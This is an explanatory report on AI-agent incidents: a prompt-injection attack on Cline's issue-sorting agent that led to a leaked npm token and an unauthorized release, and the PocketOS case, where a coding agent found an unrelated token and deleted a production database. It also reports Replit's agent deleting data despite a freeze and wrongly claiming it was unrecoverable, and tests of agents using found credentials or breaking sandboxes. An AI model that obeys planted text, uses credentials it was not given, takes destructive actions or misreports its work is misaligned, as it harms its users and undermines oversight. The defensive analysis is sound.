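The post-mortem gives no download figure. The estimate of about 4,000 comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report by StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases. The estimate is plausible because *Incident 1680* (AI Incident Database, 2026) quotes a figure of around 90,000 downloads a week, which is about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated build jobs also install packages.

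The unauthorized version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added install script, which put OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The release didn't change Cline's source code or its extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains editors. Cline considers OpenClaw harmless, and the advisory rates the incident as low severity. Likhith is more worried, because OpenClaw can run commands and read files with the user's rights and is designed to keep running in the background. Bargury thinks the severity could hardly be higher. The low rating fits what the release did, but whoever held the credential could have put a password-stealing program in the same 4,000 downloads.

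### What Khan demonstrated, and what investigators found

Khan tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. In every attempt, planted instructions led Claude to run code that an outsider could have supplied. He later said that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He worked out the rest of the route, from that code to Cline's publishing credentials, by reading the project's public workflow files, though he had already used the same technique in reports on other projects.

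Khan also noticed that several of Cline's nightly release jobs had failed between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched the traces left by a tool he had published to demonstrate this kind of attack. He concluded that someone appeared to have tampered with the jobs, but he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the issue-sorting agent.

Bargury found more direct evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. On January 28, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue on Cline's repository, with a title that closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and renamed it. Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public, so anyone watching his activity could have read the tests.

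If Bargury is right, Khan's public post on February 9 didn't give the attacker the idea. For almost four weeks after the first private report, Cline could have prevented the attack by removing the workflow. But Khan's test copy revealed the idea early, and a private copy would have been safer.

The archive shows that the account opened the issue, but not that the agent followed its instructions. Bargury dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared, but by the route he and Khan describe, the credentials could not have leaked until a nightly release job ran later. Cline confirms that an unauthorized person published the release with an exposed npm token, but its post-mortem describes the theft only as something an attacker "could" do. The issue-sorting agent is by far the most likely entry point, although none of these accounts includes a log of the token leaving the pipeline.

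The publisher's identity and motive are also uncertain. Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, partly because a day earlier it had targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had for researchers to probe. The choice of OpenClaw fits this explanation, but a researcher could have demonstrated the flaw without installing software on strangers' computers.

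### Four causes and the controls for them

Cline could have broken the likely route at any of four points with controls that already existed. GitHub has since added stronger ones.

| Cause | Control that would have limited it | Available in December 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent | Letting only people with write access start it | Yes, and on by default |
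| The agent could run shell commands and change files | A shorter list of tools | Yes |
| The agent's job shared a cache with a release job | Keeping release jobs off the cache | Yes |
| The agent's job shared a cache with a release job | A read-only cache for jobs that outsiders can start | No, GitHub added it in June 2026 |
| Credentials for test releases could publish production versions | A separate package and publishing account for test releases | Yes |
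| Credentials for test releases could publish production versions | A person's approval before npm releases a version | No, npm added it in May 2026 |

Cline ran its agent through Claude Code Action, which by default only people with write access can trigger. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the tool's security guide, labeled the setting that lifts this limit "RISKY" and advised using it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions. Cline lifted the limit for everyone, presumably so that the agent could sort issues filed by the public. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting workflow had the same setting, so a developer who copied it would have taken on the same risk.

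GitHub had no general control of this kind at the time. GitHub's announcement *Control who and what triggers GitHub Actions workflows* (2026) introduced one in June as a public preview. Administrators can now list who and which kinds of event may start workflows, and GitHub checks the list before each run. A team that wants help with public issues could let a maintainer read each issue before starting the agent, though this would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

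Cline's choice of tools is harder to justify, because an agent that sorts issues only has to read them, look at some code, and add a label or comment. Cline's agent could also run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Khan recommended allowing only file reading and the few GitHub operations the job needed. With those limits, planted instructions could still have produced a misleading comment, but the agent would have had no shell to run an outsider's program. Cline later wrote that giving a shell to a model that reads untrusted text in a pipeline is equivalent to giving one to every GitHub user.

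Many other projects could have had the same problem. In June 2026, Microsoft described a consistent pattern across several vendors' agents, in which text written by outsiders on GitHub entered the prompt of an agent with powerful tools and access to secrets.

The cache connected the agent's job to the publishing credentials. GitHub Actions keeps files from earlier runs, such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs can start faster. Jobs that run on the main branch share these files, and a job can write to the cache even if its own workflow doesn't use it. The agent's job and the nightly job that published test versions of Cline both ran on the main branch. Each had its own temporary machine, but the cache could carry altered files from one to the other, so the two jobs shared a trust domain. The read-only limit on the agent's GitHub token didn't apply to the cache.

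Cline could have avoided this by making its nightly job download everything afresh, as its production release job already did. Khan argues that saving a few minutes is not worth the risk in a job that holds publishing credentials. He points out that a change to GitHub's cache in November 2025 had made this kind of tampering much faster. On June 26, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs outsiders can start may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This would presumably have covered Cline's workflow, which started whenever someone opened an issue.

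Finally, the nightly job's credentials allowed far more than a test release required. VS Code's extension marketplace and OpenVSX, an open alternative, tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension. Cline published its test and production extensions under the same identity, so the token for either could publish both. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for test and production versions. Separate publisher accounts and npm package names would have limited a thief to publishing test releases.

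Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but that rule applied only to the production workflow. Someone with a copied token could publish from any computer without running the workflow, so nobody had to approve version 2.3.0.

### The wrong token

On February 9, Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces. On npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on npm's token page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

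Removing the workflow blocked the original attack route, but anyone who had already copied the token could still use it. The anonymous message the next day was a clear warning, and Khan passed it on. Cline replied that it had revoked every earlier token, and that it had checked all 41 npm versions published since December and found nothing unauthorized. That check could reveal past misuse, but not a stolen token that nobody had used yet. Six days after Cline's reply, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline later told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

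A shorter token lifetime might have made the mistake harmless. Since October 2025, new npm tokens that can publish have expired after seven days by default and after 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The exposed token existed by February 9 and still worked on February 17, so it can't have had the seven-day default. It may have had a longer limit, or Cline may have created it before the new rules, which left existing tokens working.

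Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. It has also removed the issue-sorting workflows, decided that any similar automation in the future will be read-only and have no shell, and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. At the time of the post-mortem, it was still setting up a formal process for security reports and arranging outside audits of its pipeline. The reporting process may matter as much as the technical repairs, since Cline fixed the workflow within half an hour once it paid attention.

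### Short-lived publishing credentials

Cline's main fix for npm was to replace long-lived tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular workflow in a particular repository. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity using the OpenID Connect standard, and npm checks that statement against the publisher registered for the package. The credential expires quickly, so the project has no permanent token that an attacker could steal or that maintainers could forget to revoke.

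For public packages built from public repositories, npm also attaches a signed provenance record identifying the source code and workflow that produced them. The unauthorized version of Cline had no such record and came from an ordinary user account. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it for these reasons 14 minutes after it appeared, according to Likhith.

Trusted publishing was already available when Cline added its agent. GitHub (2025) announced its general availability on July 31, 2025. Likhith reports that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, but Cline lists using it exclusively as a fix made after the incident. Both could be true if Cline used trusted publishing for production releases and kept a token for nightly ones. At the time, npm allowed only one trusted publisher per package, and Cline's production and nightly releases shared a package.

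Other teams had the same difficulty. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers needed workarounds or a long-lived token for releases that trusted publishing couldn't cover. GitHub removed the limit in September 2026.

Turning on trusted publishing doesn't disable old tokens either. According to npm's guide, the registry accepts both unless the owner disallows tokens in the settings. A project could therefore adopt the safer method and still be vulnerable through a forgotten token.

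An attacker who controls the release job can misuse even a short-lived credential. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, within six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they tampered with a shared cache, much as Khan had warned Cline someone could, and then published with the release job's own permissions, without stealing an npm token. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the attackers took the workflow's identity token from the memory of the running job, although npm's guide says that these short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

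If Cline had used trusted publishing and disallowed old tokens, it would probably have prevented the release on February 17, because the vulnerable workflow was gone by then and a stolen credential would have expired. Those measures might not have stopped an attacker who published from inside the nightly job in late January.

Staged publishing addresses that gap. npm holds a new version until a person approves it with two-factor authentication, and GitHub recommends letting automated workflows stage releases but not publish them directly. An attacker who took over the job could submit a malicious version but would need a maintainer's approval to release it. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release would have good reason to refuse.

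Two other changes protect the people who install packages. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub's (2026) review of its recent security work, explains that version 12 of npm turns off install scripts by default. This would have stopped version 2.3.0 from adding OpenClaw, but altered code could still have run once the user started the program. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Cline replaced the bad release in eight hours, so a project that relied on Dependabot would not have received it.

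## The PocketOS deletion: a hosting service that treated an agent like any other client

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database with a token it had found on a developer's machine. Cline's exposed npm token did no damage until an outsider used it, but the PocketOS deletion involved no attacker or planted text. PocketOS's hosting service, Railway, received a request with a valid token and carried it out, as it would have for any other program.

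### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the application, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a service's data. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single deletion request.

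The volume held PocketOS's production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

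Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected. But Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, that Cooper replied, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days. The recovery seems to have been complete, since Railway says the customer has all its data back.

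### Why one request could do so much

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms the main facts. It says the token was long-lived and worked on everything in the account. Crane had created it only to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says nothing warned him that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

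The second cause was that Railway handled deletions differently in its dashboard and its API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. A person who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Immediate deletion suited deployment scripts written in advance, but the agent at PocketOS acted on a wrong guess about what the volume was.

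The third cause was how Railway handled backups. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that Railway kept the backups on the volume itself. Abdelwahab says instead that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disaster. In either account, a single request removed both the data and every recent backup that Crane could restore without Railway's help.

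### Who was responsible

Crane blames Railway and Cursor. His complaints about immediate deletion and the backups are valid, and Railway has since changed both. But he overstates the problem when he says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or to one environment of a single project.

Abdelwahab goes too far in the other direction by saying that "the right scope existed". The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, went through the steps of creating a project token and found no way to restrict it to particular actions. A token that could change production web addresses could therefore also delete production volumes. If Crane needed the token for PocketOS's production addresses, which seems likely, even the narrowest token would have let the agent delete the database.

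Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token had called a legacy endpoint, an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay. Nobody had given the agent that token. Abdelwahab says that Railway's API had always carried out valid requests at once and that customers' deployment scripts relied on this, which suggests the behavior was less obscure than the word "legacy" implies.

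Crane's case against Cursor rests partly on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without being asked. The Daily WTF objects that a language model can't report its reasons. The model produces a plausible answer from the text in its context, which in this case included the rules. So the reply is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. It does support Crane's more useful point that written rules are only advice to a model, and something outside the model has to enforce them.

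Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people blamed Crane himself. The Daily WTF makes the most detailed case, arguing that PocketOS left a powerful key unsecured, ignored a documented warning about backups, and kept its data and recent backups with a single company. The last criticism is the strongest, because a recent copy elsewhere would have limited the damage whatever the agent did. The Daily WTF also criticizes PocketOS for keeping the key in source control, but Crane says only that it was in an unrelated file, and Railway says it was on the user's machine.

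The Daily WTF doubts that an API should ask for confirmation before deleting something, since most cloud providers don't. It thinks customers should rely on well-guarded keys with a suitable scope, but it also found that Railway didn't offer a key limited to web addresses. Both sides also discuss the safety of MCP servers, which has little bearing on this case because the agent called Railway's API directly from the shell.

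PocketOS could have reduced the loss with better backups, but Railway was in the best position to prevent it. A delay in one function would have protected every Railway customer, including those who had never read the warning. Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge without knowing how PocketOS had configured Cursor. In the days after the deletion, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

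### Which controls would have stopped it

Cursor's sandbox should have blocked the request. Cursor's *Terminal*, a guide to its settings as of about two weeks after the deletion, describes a sandbox that is on by default and blocks network access. Even with network access on, the standard list of permitted domains didn't include Railway. The agent would have had to ask for approval before running the command outside the sandbox.

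The request went through, so PocketOS had presumably turned the sandbox off, exempted the command, opened the network or approved the request. Crane doesn't mention the sandbox in his post or say which mode he used. One mode, "Run Everything", skipped both the sandbox and the prompts. Inconvenience also gave people a reason to leave the sandbox. In *Sandbox Network access*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user whose agent couldn't reach a font service was advised to switch to approving each command by hand.

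The controls in other products would have had mixed results, depending on their settings.

| Control | When it would have stopped the deletion | When it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | The agent could read only the project, and the token was elsewhere | The agent could read the whole machine, or the token was in the project |
| Network allowlist | Railway wasn't on the list | The developer had allowed Railway for the staging work |
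| Credential masking | The developer had hidden the token completely | Nobody had listed the token, or the proxy could add it to requests to Railway |
| Repository limits | Never | Always, because the request didn't involve a repository |

By default, Cursor's sandbox, like Claude Code's, let commands read files across the machine. Cursor's later guide, *Run Modes*, lists a stricter option, added on October 1, 2026, that requires the agent to ask before reading anything outside the project's folder. The older behavior is still the default. The stricter option, or a virtual machine containing only the project, as in SideKernel, would have worked if the token was outside that folder. If the token was inside it, the developer would have had to hide the file containing it.

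If the agent didn't need Railway for its task, the simplest protection would have been a network allowlist that left Railway out. But the staging environment was on Railway too, so a developer could reasonably have allowed the address. The allowlist would then have let deletions through along with harmless requests, because Railway's *Public API* documentation gives one address for all of them. Copilot's firewall can allow part of a site, but it wouldn't have helped for the same reason. Blocking only the deletions would have required a proxy that read each request and recognized the ones that delete things.

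Masking hides a token's value but doesn't limit what the token can do. If Claude Code's proxy had held this token and Railway had been an approved destination, the proxy would have added the real token to the deletion request. A developer might also never have thought to mask this token, since it was in a file unrelated to the work.

Rules about branches and pull requests protect code, but the agent deleted data without changing any code. A hosted agent such as Copilot cloud agent would probably not have had the token, because it works on a copy of the repository in a separate environment. This isolation would not help if someone had committed the token to the repository.

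Cursor has since made a mode called Auto-review its recommended default. In this mode, a second model reviews commands that can't run in the sandbox, and users can add instructions in plain English, such as requiring approval for every command for a particular cloud service. The second model might well have flagged an unrequested deletion, though Cursor warns that it can make mistakes. Cursor also has a setting that prevents the agent from deleting files automatically, but its description covers files and the shell's delete command, so the setting probably wouldn't block a request to delete a disk on someone else's server.

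*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which assesses losses caused by AI systems, gives PocketOS a control score of C0. The score would improve only if production credentials, deletion functions and backups were out of the agent's reach or required independent approval. Railway would also have to keep the backups somewhere the same failure couldn't affect, such as a separate account or region. A developer can arrange some of this, but only Railway could change how its API deletes a volume.

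### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay on volume deletions to deletions made through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* says the deletion at PocketOS prompted the change. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, so they no longer seem to vanish along with the volume.

With the delay in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself as soon as he noticed it. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is fair for this exact case. But the agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend could have returned on Monday after the 48 hours had passed. The delay also covers only whole volumes. If an agent logs in to a database and deletes records, Railway cannot use the delay to restore them.

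Railway promised to make it clearer what access each token provides. As of December 2026, its documentation still lists account, workspace and project tokens, and describes no way to limit any of them to particular operations. A token created to manage web addresses in production can therefore also delete production data.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which lets users choose the projects an agent may reach and issues short-lived tokens, so users don't have to store a token in a file. This is an improvement over the token PocketOS used. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" through the server is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a function it is allowed to use. The server also doesn't prevent an agent with a shell from finding an old token and contacting the API directly. Another feature, Guardrails, lets administrators disable certain actions, but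 at the time its two policies covered only public web addresses and public network connections.

Some experimental evidence supports Railway's emphasis on recovery. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used a script, without a model, to make 22 typical mistakes in four database systems. The minimum backup arrangements that the vendors document undid every loss of the tracked records. The researchers also ran agents with small open models on nine systems, eight of which allow restricted accounts. Accounts with the minimum permissions that vendors recommend reduced losses on six of the eight, but the effect was clear on only two. One reason the effect was limited is that most of these accounts could still delete individual records, which many applications need to do.

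In 215 of the 392 agent trials that ended in a permanent loss, the only thing lost was a backup copy of one table, stored next to the original. Many of these losses came from a task in which the agent had to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. The task's design accounts for much of this count, but an agent tidying up a real database could easily make the same mistake.

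### Replit in 2025, and a similar loss in July 2026

The best-known earlier case involved Replit, a service for building and hosting applications with an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent when it deleted his application's production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Nothing enforced the freeze because it was only an instruction.

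The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. This is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own mistakes. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, when the agent caused damage, it left no usable account of it at least 20% of the time, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Masad called this unacceptable and announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Separation addresses the cause more directly than another instruction would, because an agent connected only to a development database can't delete production data by mistake. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment,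 but the agent found a token that worked in both staging and production.

Kaya and colleagues compare these two incidents with a third, in which an agent deleted the production database of the education site DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because the hosting company had a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

A developer whose agent deleted a database in July 2026 was less fortunate. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed, and it's my fault"), describes the developer's account on Reddit. Claude Opus 5 was reworking part of a personal website and had direct access to its live database. It used a migration tool, which updates a database's structure. The tool needed a disposable database for a comparison, but the agent gave it the live one. The tool cleared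 all 22 tables, as it was designed to do. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild part of the site.

This agent didn't have to look for a credential, because the developer had given it one that could change everything. It also never explicitly requested a deletion, so a filter for the word "delete" in its commands might have missed the danger. A separate test database or read-only access to the live one would have prevented the loss.

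### How often models use credentials they find

Kaya and colleagues also tested whether an agent would use a credential that nobody had given it. They gave agents restricted accounts and left an administrator's login in a table that some of them came across. An agent with the small model Qwen3.5-9B used the login in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and one with Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. Most of these uses came after the database had refused a request. The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly when it ran into a credential problem. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers made this count afterwards. They had planned a different test, but no agent found the login in it.

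Anthropic tests its larger models for similar behavior by deliberately weakening a sandbox and measuring how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results Anthropic reported in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

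A test like this is useful for comparing models. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to suggest that a newer model is much less likely to do what the PocketOS agent did. But the test can't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, where sandboxes differ and most tasks involve no stray credential. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

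Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 3.1% chance of using an outside credential or file in each comparable situation, it would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100 of them. The test also doesn't measure the resulting harm, which depends on what the credential permits. At PocketOS, using a stray token once was enough to cause the deletion.
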